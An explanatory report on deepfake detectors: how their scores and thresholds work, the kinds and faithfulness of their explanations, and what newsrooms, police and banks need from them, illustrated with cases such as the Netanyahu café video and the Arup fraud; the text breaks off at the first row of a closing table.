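# Real-or-fake deepfake detectors in high-stakes use, and what explanation adds

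## What a deepfake detector reports and what an explanation can add

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it can pass as genuine. A deepfake detector is software that judges from the file itself whether it is a deepfake. Newsrooms, police forces and banks run detectors on material they did not make and often cannot trace. Usually they get back only the word "real" or "fake", or a number for how strongly the file resembles known fakes. A bare verdict is a label or number that comes with nothing a person could check. Researchers, forensic examiners and lawyers disagree over whether a bare verdict is enough to justify publishing a picture, charging a suspect or turning away a customer. They also disagree over what the explanations that newer tools attach to their verdicts are worth.

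### What counts as a fake

Definitions of a deepfake vary a little. Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics*, a guide for examiners that follows the methods of the software vendor Amped, gives two. Under the EU's AI Act, a deepfake "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The British police definition covers digitally created and altered content but does not mention context.

The forgeries come in several kinds. In a fully generated picture, a model produces every pixel, typically from a written prompt. A face swap changes the identity of a person in a video but keeps the pose and expression. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) distinguishes it from reenactment, which transfers one person's movements onto another's face, and from lip-syncing, which generates mouth movements to fit a soundtrack. In a local edit, a model fills in one region of an authentic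 photograph, such as an object or part of the background. A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. It can make up a whole recording or just a few words spliced into a real one.

Genuine photos may also have been processed by AI. Phones use neural networks to merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges before the owner sees the photo, and social networks compress it again. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that phones now compute photographs instead of taking them, and found that most of the detectors they tested lost accuracy on raw images from recent iPhones. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, studied the effect of phone processing on a larger scale, using 9,115 smartphone photos from the web. They count a photo as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever the phone did to it afterwards, and as fake only if a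 generative model made up its content. Many detectors flagged these photos as fake, but heavier processing was not clearly the reason. Of twelve detectors, two raised more false alarms on photos from phones with heavier processing, four raised fewer, and six showed no measurable difference. Almost none of the photos came from phones released since 2021, so the question remains open for phones now on sale.

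Detector makers define "fake" differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SSAFE*, count a picture as fake only if a text-to-image model made all of it, and leave edited pictures out. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose makers merged two of a dataset's categories, fully synthetic and locally tampered images, into "fake". If both detectors were given a real photograph with one object painted in, Lee and colleagues' could return "real" and the other could return "fake", and each would be right by its makers' definition. A user who sees only the label cannot tell which definition was used.

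### From file to label

The detector that Lee and colleagues built is about as simple as current detectors get. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with known labels, some of them photographs and the rest made by eight image generators. They passed each picture through an encoder, a network that other researchers had already trained on pictures together with text. The encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features. Training the detector leaves the encoder unchanged and only searches for a weight for each feature, plus one constant, that make the weighted sum high for fakes and low for photographs.

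Suppose a picture editor now submits a photograph of a minister at a private dinner. The encoder computes the features f, and the detector computes a score between 0 and 1:

h(x) = σ(w·f + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w stands for the weights, b for the constant, and σ converts any sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 1.5 gives a score of 0.82, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold, here 0.5, and labels the file fake if the score is higher. The editor sees "fake" at 0.82, just as she would at 0.51 or 0.99. On AIGIBench, a public test set, this detector correctly labelled 98.6% of the real pictures and 80.1% of the fakes. Detectors for video and sound commonly score short windows of a recording but otherwise work in much the same way.

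No step in this chain represents a crooked shadow or a sixth finger as such. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) studied what the features respond to. They trained similar detectors on 162,000 fakes and as many photographs. They then used a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to rebuild real photographs, making a series of copies of each. Most copies showed the same scene as the original, yet the score climbed towards "fake" as the model rebuilt the picture more deeply. The score was driven by slight statistical irregularities in the pixels that a viewer would not notice.

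Detectors can also learn features that have no bearing on authenticity. The photographs in training sets are mostly JPEG files and the generated images mostly PNG files, so a detector can predict the label from the format alone. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, measured the effect in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file (50% is guessing). One detector that they fine-tuned on a standard training set fell to an AUC of 12% under the least favourable combination of formats, meaning that it usually scored genuine images as more likely to be fake than the fakes. Their method uses no generated images in training and starts from pairs of descriptions such as "an AI-generated image" and "a real image". It averaged 98.2% over 24 test sets and reached 94.6% under its worst combination of formats.

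### Moving the threshold

AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate fake files from genuine ones, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. A user who needs a label also needs a threshold, and the detector can then label genuine files fake or fake files genuine. The false positive rate is the share of genuine files that the detector labels fake. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but lets more fakes through.

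UnivFD, a 2023 detector and one of the twelve that von Stryk and Keuper tested, is an extreme case. With a threshold fitted to an older generation of fakes, it raised false alarms on only 0.2% of the phone photos but caught almost none of the modern fakes in a 2026 benchmark. When von Stryk and Keuper moved the threshold to the point where UnivFD errs equally often on the benchmark's real and fake pictures, it flagged 39.1% of the same phone photos. Intermediate thresholds still miss most of the fakes. One that allows false alarms on 1% of the benchmark's real pictures catches 2.9% of its fakes, and one that allows 5% catches 10.3%.

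Stronger detectors offer a better trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms, but they don't remove it. At one fixed threshold, the method of Xu and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 93.7%, which is the average of the shares of genuine and of fake files that it labelled correctly. The customary threshold of 0.5 gives very different results from one detector to another. It produced false positive rates below 1% for some detectors and between 52% and 59% for another on the real photographs in *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), an overview of the field, treats the choice of threshold as part of an evaluation, because the score leads to an action such as a human review, a takedown or a ban on posting. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding which kind of mistake is worse. A score of 0.82 doesn't necessarily mean an 82% chance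 that the file is fake, since that chance depends on calibration and on how common fakes are among the files that come in.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in how much they assert, and therefore in how many ways they can be wrong.

The most limited explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of a file most influenced the score. Red around the mouth means that the mouth strongly influenced the score, but it doesn't show whether anyone altered the mouth. The claim about influence can itself be tested. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out, for software that processes language, that erasing the supposedly decisive part and running the software again should change the verdict.

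Localisation marks the pixels, frames or seconds that someone altered. The result is a mask for a picture or a time stamp for a recording, such as 0:14 to 0:17. This is a claim about the file, so anyone who has the original can check its accuracy. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) reports that a method needing comparatively little supervision in training reached a pixel-level F1 of 29% to 49% on AI-edited images, depending on the generator. F1 penalises both missed pixels and wrongly marked ones. The mask also has its own threshold, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the F1 for edits made with the generator Flux.1 from 29% to 19%. Vanian and colleagues object that localisation in practice often marks the entire face, which leaves the viewer to guess what is wrong with it.

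When an explanation names a cue, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, garbled lettering on a sign, or a blending edge along the jaw, anyone with the picture can check for it. *DF-CBM* (2026) describes a detector that uses a fixed vocabulary of such cues, each tied to a part of the face, partly because free-form text is hard to match to a spot in the image.

A written rationale is free-form text, usually produced by a vision-language model, an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. In *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) asked contestants in a public competition for two rationales per picture, a detailed one for forensic analysts and a short one for everybody else. More sentences leave more room for error. Narang and colleagues give examples of a rationale that attributes the right kind of flaw to the wrong object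 and another that identifies the right object but gives incorrect evidence. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared its own system with rivals and found that one rarely gave a more specific location than "at the center of the image", while another wrote fluent descriptions that sometimes did not match the picture.

A human examiner's report commits its author to more than any other kind of explanation does. Forensic Focus recommends using a detector only to decide which files deserve attention. The examiner then inspects the metadata, compression traces, perspective, shadows and pixel noise, and considers whether ordinary processing could account for the findings. The examiner records the file, tools and settings in the report so that a second examiner can repeat the work and disagree with it. The conclusion can also be narrower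 than a detector's, for instance that the part of the picture showing a certain person is unreliable.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

In a hypothetical case, someone uses an AI editing tool to paste a pistol into an otherwise authentic photograph of a man at a café table, and a detector labels the file fake.

Suppose the accompanying text points to unnaturally smooth skin on the man's hands. This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, because AI pictures often have such skin, but it is wrong because these hands are real. If the text instead points out that the cup casts a shadow and the pistol does not, the explanation is correct, because it identifies a real sign of forgery in the right place. It may still not be faithful. A faithful explanation reports what produced the detector's "fake" verdict, and the pistol may have played no part in that. *AI-Generated Image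 Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that most current detectors react to processing traces across the whole picture and hardly at all to the altered region. One of them flagged 91% of genuine photographs that had only been passed through an image generator's compression stage.

Similar processing affects some detectors less. In tests by Cozzolino and colleagues, it lowered the share of genuine photographs that their detector labelled correctly from 97.9% to 95.5%. But that detector also relies on invisible traces, so a remark about the missing shadow would not faithfully explain its result either.

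Whether an explanation needs to be correct or faithful depends on its use. Someone who has to show that the pistol was added needs a correct explanation but does not need a faithful one, because the shadow is missing whether or not any software responded to it. Someone who has to decide how far to trust the detector on the next file needs a faithful explanation, especially if it reveals a poor reason for the verdict. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) reports that detectors flag genuine video more often when the person in it is not speaking. The gap persisted for all 16 detectors on one collection of conversations and for 15 of 16 on two others, even after the thresholds were reset separately for each collection to aim for an overall false positive rate of 5%. "The mouth hardly moves" could be a faithful explanation of some of those verdicts, and it would be a good reason to disregard them.

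Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who takes it for the software's actual reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes testing faithfulness as an open problem. The way developers build current tools gives some reason for concern. The winning team in the competition that Narang and colleagues ran used one group of models for the verdict and a different model for the words. In the system that *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) proposes, the detector is already locked when a user asks for an explanation, and the text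 then presents evidence for its verdict. Such a text can be correct, but producing it separately does not ensure that it reflects how the detector reached the verdict.

### Three positions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what a detector should provide. Many forensic examiners want evidence that another person can check. Forensic Focus treats a detector's output only as an investigative lead, and Vanian and colleagues call a simple label insufficient wherever someone has to account for a decision. Others care more about measured error rates than reasons. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), an evaluation of a detection system by its own makers, favours judging a detector by the share of fakes it catches at a fixed, low false positive rate. On this view, a tool with a good record on similar files doesn't need to explain its verdict. Others would look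 beyond the pixels first, to the file's provenance (the record of who made it, with what device, and how it was changed) and the circumstances in which it surfaced. These groups disagree partly about evidence and partly about law: what a score means, how tools produce their explanations, whether those explanations are correct and faithful, whether they improve anyone's judgement, and what a court requires before it will consider a machine's verdict.

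## The case for explanation in newsrooms, police work and banking

People who want checkable evidence from a detector argue that nobody can contest a bare verdict, because it gives the person it harms no evidence to dispute. They also argue that the word "fake" does not identify which part of a file is false, and that the right next step for an editor, a detective or a bank depends on what the forger altered. Finally, they say that a visible reason lets a user notice when the tool has made a mistake.

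Papers on explainable detection often open by arguing that a detector has limited practical value if it cannot give its reasons. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review whose lead author works at a police institute in China, makes this argument about forensic work, journalism and content moderation. It says a court needs a chain of evidence that identifies the manipulated regions, "not merely a probabilistic score". It describes ideal software as working like a forensic expert, marking the edge of a face swap or pointing out that a face does not fit the movements of the head.

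In *From Prediction to Explanation*, Tariq, Woo and colleagues (2025) argue that investigators must be able to trace, explain and justify why a tool flagged a picture. Their system produces a heatmap, then a caption for it, then a fuller account from a language model that the user can question. In one sample caption, the strongest activation is on the eyes, forehead and nose. Those features make up most of the face in a portrait, and the caption doesn't identify anything wrong with them. This is a weakness of one tool, though, and whether the claims hold depends on what the explanation is for.

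### What an editor can tell readers

Editors have to tell readers what is wrong with a picture they withdraw, or why they stand by one that is disputed. A detector score of 0.82 doesn't help them explain either decision.

On 28 November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching a football game with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark in it, an invisible signal that an image generator adds to its output. Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and he posted another version with those photos blocked out, in which the tool found no watermark. A watermark reader is not a detector in the strict sense, because it looks for a signal added on purpose, but its result can mislead in the same way as a detector's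 label. AI had changed the file, but people could easily take that to mean that the scene never happened. A mask marking the blurred photos as the altered area would have cleared up most of the confusion at once.

Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a similar case in Scotland. The politician John Swinney shared a picture from a party press call in which the billboard looked different from the one in agency photographs of the same event. The party told Full Fact that someone had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". It did not answer when asked whether whoever edited it had used AI. A news editor who wanted to print the picture would have needed to know that the billboard was the doubtful part, which a single real-or-fake label for the whole file would not have shown.

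Some edits to real scenes do change the story. The Express Tribune's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, describes a sharp, widely shared picture of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. Several media outlets published it. Experts told AFP that such "enhanced" pictures subtly distort people's view of the war, even though the events are real.

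Detectors treat this middle ground very differently. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They took 15 genuine pictures related to the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered versions of each. The first version only improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the second changed the picture's meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike or smoke above a nuclear site. Hive and Sightengine labelled 27% of the lightly edited pictures AI-generated, compared with 80% for ZeroGPT, 87% for AI or Not and 93% for ScamAI.

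The makers' replies explain part of the spread. A founder of ScamAI told NewsGuard that its model counts any AI filter as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said its base model is meant to flag only pictures that AI has made or heavily edited. Sightengine's tolerance also led it to pass ten of the 15 pictures whose meaning NewsGuard had changed. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures, and the labels alone did not show whether the tools disagreed about the picture or about what counts as manipulation.

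Whole-file labels can also hide a forgery. *The Hydra Problem*, by the makers of a tool called ImageWhisperer, reports that a face swap often changes less than 5% of a picture, so a scanner that assesses the whole picture may label it probably authentic. Their own detector passed a composite in which a software engineer had pasted a real image of himself in front of the real Eiffel Tower. The makers have an interest in this argument because they sell such a tool, but NewsGuard's results with heavily edited pictures are consistent with it.

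A newsroom may have to withdraw a whole batch of images when it cannot yet tell which ones are fake. In March 2026, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. The photographs had come through the normal trade in agency pictures, and the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws found that it had already used some doubtful images unknowingly. Removing the batch was a sensible precaution, but it probably removed genuine pictures too. Evidence about individual files, and about regions within them, would let an agency withdraw fewer pictures.

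### What fact-checkers ask for

Much of the published evidence about journalists' needs comes from WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video. In March 2023 it set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights groups with forensic specialists. The specialists analyse suspicious files, and WITNESS puts their findings into language fact-checkers can use.

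*Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), by shirin anlen of WITNESS, describes some of the cases. In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, and noise and compression interfered with others. In Sudan, a walkie-talkie recording seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians, but the tools had not been trained on radio traffic. The analysts reported low confidence and preferred to give no answer rather than a bad one. In Mexico, journalists ran two versions of a picture of President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo through public detectors and got contradictory results. The force's specialists, who had better tools, concluded that one of the pictures had been manipulated.

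In the Sudanese and Cambodian cases, the fact-checkers needed a warning that the tool had not been trained on that kind of sound or that language. A heatmap would not have helped. Much of what WITNESS asks for is information of this kind. In *TRIED*, the report that sets out WITNESS's benchmark for detection tools, anlen and Wojciak (2025) write that fact-checkers often report difficulty interpreting confidence scores. They want developers to describe the training data in general terms, explain how poor quality or background noise may affect a result, mark the manipulated moments and regions, supply information such as timestamps, and say when they last updated the tool. Of these, only marking the moments and regions explains a verdict about a particular file. The others help the user decide whether to use the tool on the file or how to interpret the result.

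The benchmark, whose name is short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection, is a checklist, not a scored test. Its six headings are performance on real-world material, transparency, accessibility, fairness, durability, and fit with other verification methods. The transparency heading covers whether a tool avoids labels such as "real" and "fake". Such labels, anlen and Wojciak argue, convey false confidence and suggest that anything made with AI is a deception.

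They also warn that someone who knows exactly what a detector looks for can make a forgery that avoids it, so they recommend that developers disclose a tool's purpose and the kinds of media it handles but keep specific manipulation patterns and source code private. That advice is hard to reconcile with the demand for detailed reasons, because a forger could submit drafts to a public tool and use its explanations to improve them. Restricting detailed reports to vetted users would reduce the problem, but it would also exclude many of the small newsrooms that WITNESS is trying to help.

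WITNESS, the organisation that has argued most concretely for explanations, also wants to know how often detectors are wrong. It worked with Microsoft and Northwestern University to build a test set of more than 50,000 pictures, videos and recordings, and Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) argues that a modest number of samples from as many generators as possible makes a better test than millions from a few. In a submission to NIST, the US standards institute, WITNESS (2025) asked for evaluations like TRIED to become part of the standards for detecting AI-made content.

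One of the force's cases shows a limit that better explanations may not remove. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The specialists confirmed that it was authentic but struggled to give evidence, because proving that nobody manipulated a file is harder than showing that somebody did. An explanation of a "fake" verdict can mark a region of the file, but a genuine file has no such region. In anlen's account, the Ghanaian video was convincing because it had several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, which the AI of the time could hardly have faked together. An editor can print these reasons, though they come from watching the video and not from a detector.

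### A genuine video that scored 96.9%

Five detectors judged NewsGuard's 15 genuine photographs and got ten of 75 verdicts wrong, or 13.3%. ScamAI called six of the photographs AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. But 15 pictures are too few to establish a low error rate. A tool that wrongly flags one genuine picture in ten would still get all 15 right about 20% of the time. Hive had also produced the best-known false alarm of the war two months earlier.

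In March 2026 rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Some people thought they could see six fingers on his hand in one video. His office responded with a video of him drinking coffee in a café, which made things worse, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* quotes a 15 March post on X claiming that an AI-detecting app had shown the café video to be "96.9% created with AI". Blachez and colleagues identified the app as Hive, which had given a 96.9% probability that the clip was AI-generated. The post misreported that probability as the share of the video that was fake. Grok, the chatbot built into X, separately told users that the video was a deepfake.

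Journalists settled the matter without a detector. They matched details of the interior to a café near Jerusalem and confirmed the time of the visit from photographs the café had posted, according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. Blachez and colleagues also found that other pictures and videos from the same place matched. They think a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background, and that this probably triggered Hive's detector. Hive did not answer their questions.

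If that is what happened, the case supports the claim that a visible reason exposes a mistake. An editor who saw that the tool had marked only the background would have recognised the blur as a common effect and had good grounds for disregarding the 96.9%. People sharing the number would also have found it harder to convince others, since a mark on the wall behind Netanyahu is poor evidence that he is dead. But this only works if the mark is in the right place, because a heatmap that coloured the whole frame would have looked like confirmation.

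The same episode is also evidence against the claim, because people had plenty of visible reasons for their doubts. In a viral post, someone asked why Netanyahu's cup was still full after a large sip, according to an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026). When he released a third video, this time with the US ambassador, people zoomed in on his ears and decided that they did not match older pictures. Anyone could check these details, but viewers did not know how much cups and ears vary from one ordinary video to the next. A checkable reason helps people who can tell an odd detail from a sign of forgery, but it may only strengthen the convictions of those who can't. Experience may also matter in another way. In an experiment on false news articles, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) found that written explanations improved the judgements of crowdworkers but not those of journalists.

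People can also fabricate explanations. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes the response to photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user who claimed to be a visual-effects artist declared the pictures very likely AI-generated, and posted brightly coloured "heatmaps" of them with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. A forensic researcher who examined the heatmaps said they did not pick out any meaningful flaws. Another expert believed AI had made the heatmaps themselves, and pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map". Kouchari posted his flat originals beside the heavily processed versions, but this had little effect. A second photographer had in fact recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

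A few days later, an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute used error level analysis to argue that a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran had been manipulated. This method saves a JPEG again and maps how much each area changes, since an inserted area may change differently from its surroundings. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists some of the alleged signs, including an oddly uniform noise texture across the crowd. But the institute had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons. Taking a screenshot compresses the picture again, so the map was not useful evidence about the original photograph. PolitiFact found the photograph was authentic. The institute's thread still drew more than 600,000 views, and anlen and Alimardani think the correction reached far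 fewer people.

Defenders of explanation can fairly reply that the institute's published reasoning made its error discoverable. The journalist Craig Silverman could expose it because the institute had published its images, and the Instagram buttons were visible in them. Had it posted only its software's verdict of "94% fake", he would have had nothing to find. But the published reasoning also made the accusation more persuasive until he exposed the error, and that delay matters in a war. Eurovision News Spotlight's *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war* puts the window for finding, verifying and clearing eyewitness footage at about 30 minutes, after which old and unrelated videos flood in. Conventional fact-checking takes hours or days, according to a guide for reporters from GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

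Deepfake detectors would have helped little with most false claims about the war, whether or not they explained their verdicts. AFP had published more than 500 debunks by April 2026, and only a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI.

### Seized pictures and the search for victims

The claim that the next step depends on what someone altered is strongest in police work, especially in investigations of child sexual abuse. A seized computer can hold more pictures than officers could examine closely, so forces first match the files against databases of known material. The Home Office has said that its Child Abuse Image Database can cut the review of a 10,000-picture case from about three days to an hour. Matching works only for pictures that police have seen before, so a person must examine newly generated pictures along with new photographs of real children.

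In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in Operation Cumberland, an investigation into a group that distributed fully AI-generated child abuse images. It warned that the growing volume of such material makes it harder for investigators to identify offenders and victims. British law also prohibits "pseudo-photographs", so the label "fake" mainly affects whether officers look for a child victim, and does not settle whether someone has committed an offence.

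In child abuse investigations, the label "fake" covers situations that call for different action. If a model generated the whole picture, there may be no child to find, but police still need to identify the offender. If someone put a real girl's face on a generated body, officers need to find and protect that girl, who may live near the suspect. If someone used an AI tool to disguise the victim in a photograph of real abuse, a child may be in immediate danger, and dismissing the picture as AI-generated could leave her or him without help.

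It also matters which parts of a picture are fake, because investigators identify victims partly from backgrounds. Europol has for years asked the public to recognise objects such as packaging and clothing from abuse images. A carrier bag from a local shop can be a valuable clue, but it would mislead investigators if an AI model had generated it. A reliable mask would show officers which details they could use, which a real-or-fake verdict alone cannot do, however accurate it is.

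During the first sort, however, explanations help less than this suggests. If a seizure contained 100,000 unmatched pictures and a detector flagged half of them as fake, an officer who spent 20 seconds reading the reason for each flag would need about 278 hours. If 200 of the unmatched pictures showed real children, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine photographs, it would put about ten of those 200 into the fake pile. The police need to know that error rate, measured on pictures like the ones they seize, before they decide how much of the fake pile to leave unexamined. Officers will have time to read detailed reasons later, for the few hundred files on which the investigation depends.

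AI-sharpened pictures can also mislead police and the public. After US officers shot a man named Pretti, social-media users shared an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video of the shooting. He was holding a phone in the grainy original, but some people who saw the enhanced version thought it was a weapon, according to an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026). Labelling the enhanced frame "fake" would have been correct by many detector makers' definitions, but a reader might then have doubted the shooting itself, while labelling it "real" would have implied that the shape in his hand was accurate. It would be more useful for an investigator to learn that the scene is genuine but the detail in the hand is unreliable, and then to get the original video.

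The last requirement is a record that people who weren't present for the analysis can check. A suspect's lawyer may want a different expert to repeat the analysis, so the police need records as full as a forensic examiner's, including the software version and the output. Courts have their own rules on admitting such evidence, but police need the records long before a trial. In England and Wales, they must keep relevant material and reveal it to the prosecutor, including material that may weaken the case. If one detector labels a video fake and another labels it genuine, both results belong in the file. This will happen, given how often NewsGuard's five tools disagreed. A defence expert who receives two conflicting scores can do little more than report the conflict. With two masks, the expert can examine where the tools differ and may find out why.

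An explanation written after the event should not replace this record. A paragraph about an unnatural jawline may help a detective decide where to look, but the defence needs to be able to run the same software on the same file and get the same result, and a language model may word its reasons differently on every run.

### Refused customers and stopped payments

A fraudster may use a deepfake to open a bank account in a false name, persuade an employee to send money, or support an insurance claim. The complaint that nobody can contest a verdict given without explanation is strongest in banking, because the person affected is often a customer with no newsroom or lawyer to help them.

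Outsiders can contest a detector's verdict without seeing the reasons for it, at least if they can collect several cases and get the company's attention. Full Fact (2026), the British fact-checking charity, investigated five pictures shared by politicians that Google's SynthID detector, which reads AI watermarks, had labelled as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them denied it, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. A challenge based on a single file is less likely to succeed. When The Intercept (2026) repeatedly checked an altered photograph from the White House, Google's system first reported signs of Google's own AI, then on the third attempt reported that Google's AI had not made the picture, with nothing to show which answer was right.

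Suppose a bank asks new customers for a short selfie video, and its detector flags a genuine applicant because her phone smooths faces automatically. If the bank tells her this, she can turn the smoothing off and try again. If it only refuses her, she cannot tell whether the problem was the phone, the light or her passport. But she most needs a second way to prove who she is, such as taking her passport to a branch, which can overturn the verdict without explaining it. An explanation makes the video check work more often, and it matters most at an online bank with no branches.

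Some customers who are refused credit or a contract have a legal right to reasons. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule covers loans and credit cards but not ordinary deposit accounts. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month following an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

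The ruling concerned credit scoring. If courts also apply it to automated identity checks that use deepfake detectors, the word "actually" means that the customer would be entitled to a faithful explanation, and a list of flaws that a language model compiled afterwards would not count as one.

Other duties limit what a bank can tell the customer. US banks have to send suspicious-activity reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, and must not tell the customer that they have done so. A detailed refusal could reveal the report, and it would also help a real fraudster prepare the next attempt. Bank staff still need the details themselves, because they generally have 30 days from detecting the suspicious facts to file the report, which must include a narrative of what happened and why it is suspicious. An investigator can do more with "The outline of the face flickers whenever the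 applicant turns, and the video came through virtual-camera software" than with "The detector returned 0.91."

FinCEN's alert of November 2024 showed where a detector's output fits into such a report. The agency had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially of false identity documents that criminals used to get past identity checks. Its warning signs included identity documents that contradict each other, a webcam plug-in during a live check, a device location that does not match the customer's papers, and a flag from deepfake-detection software. FinCEN cautioned that no single sign is conclusive, so it treated a bare verdict from a detector as a lead to combine with other facts, much as forensic examiners do.

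US regulators have not demanded explanations in their later statements. In April 2025 Michael Barr, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, urged banks to counter deepfakes with facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioural biometrics, which recognises customers by habits such as how they type. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious-activity report. This spares banks some paperwork, but it may also mean that a bank keeps no record when an employee examines a flagged video and decides it is genuine. The bank would need those records of false alarms to work out its detector's false positive rate.

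Supervisors of model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model, care about explanations but do not require one for every decision. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, under principles that took effect in May 2024, expects banks that use internal models to set their capital to have their models validated independently. A bank may count a lack of explainability towards a model's complexity, which affects how much scrutiny the model gets. Under these principles, a well-tested detector without explanations would face closer scrutiny but no automatic ban. Vendors are selling explanations even without such a requirement. Singal (2026), in *Cyberette launches deepfake forensics platform to show where media was manipulated*, reports on a platform that marks manipulated regions and time codes and prepares reports for fraud and identity teams.

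The best-known payment fraud with a deepfake shows how little an explanation can matter. Tariq and colleagues mention it as the $25 million fraud in Hong Kong, and the victim was the British engineering firm Arup. In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing until a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to take part. Everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about 200 million Hong Kong dollars, to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

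If a detector had reported during the call that the finance chief's lips did not match his words, the employee would have had to judge a technical observation under pressure, while apparent superiors waited. A poor connection can cause the same mismatch, and a convincing performance had already overcome the employee's earlier suspicion. Ending the call and ringing the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have established whether he had asked for the money. A call-back also works against a forged email or a good human impersonator, and it does not depend on a detector's error rate.

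A bare warning might still have helped if the company had required a call-back after any warning. Under that rule, the detector needs to be sensitive and quick, but it does not need to give reasons. Banks can sometimes delay a payment long enough to make the call. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, though they must tell the customer about the delay. A call-back does not help when someone opens a first account under a stolen identity, because the number on the application belongs to the fraudster and the bank has no trusted number to ring.

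When a claimant edits a photograph, an insurer also needs to know which pixels changed. In English law, a claimant who adds a second dent to a photograph of a damaged car has exaggerated the loss and can forfeit the whole claim. But in *Versloot Dredging* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that a lie told to support a valid claim does not defeat it if the lie turns out to make no difference to the claimant's right to be paid. Someone who edits a picture of real damage to hide an untidy garage has probably told that kind of lie. A detector could label both photographs "fake", even though the insurer might owe the second claimant the full amount and the first nothing. The insurer usually has days or weeks to work out what was changed, and can send someone to look at the car.

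The table sets out these differences. Where no rule or source above fixes the time available, the entry is an estimate.

| Task | What someone must decide | Time available | Evidence that the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Publish, hold or withdraw a picture or video | About 30 minutes for new eyewitness footage; hours or days for a full check | Which part is doubtful and whether it changes the story; whether the tool suits this kind of file; independent confirmation of place and time |
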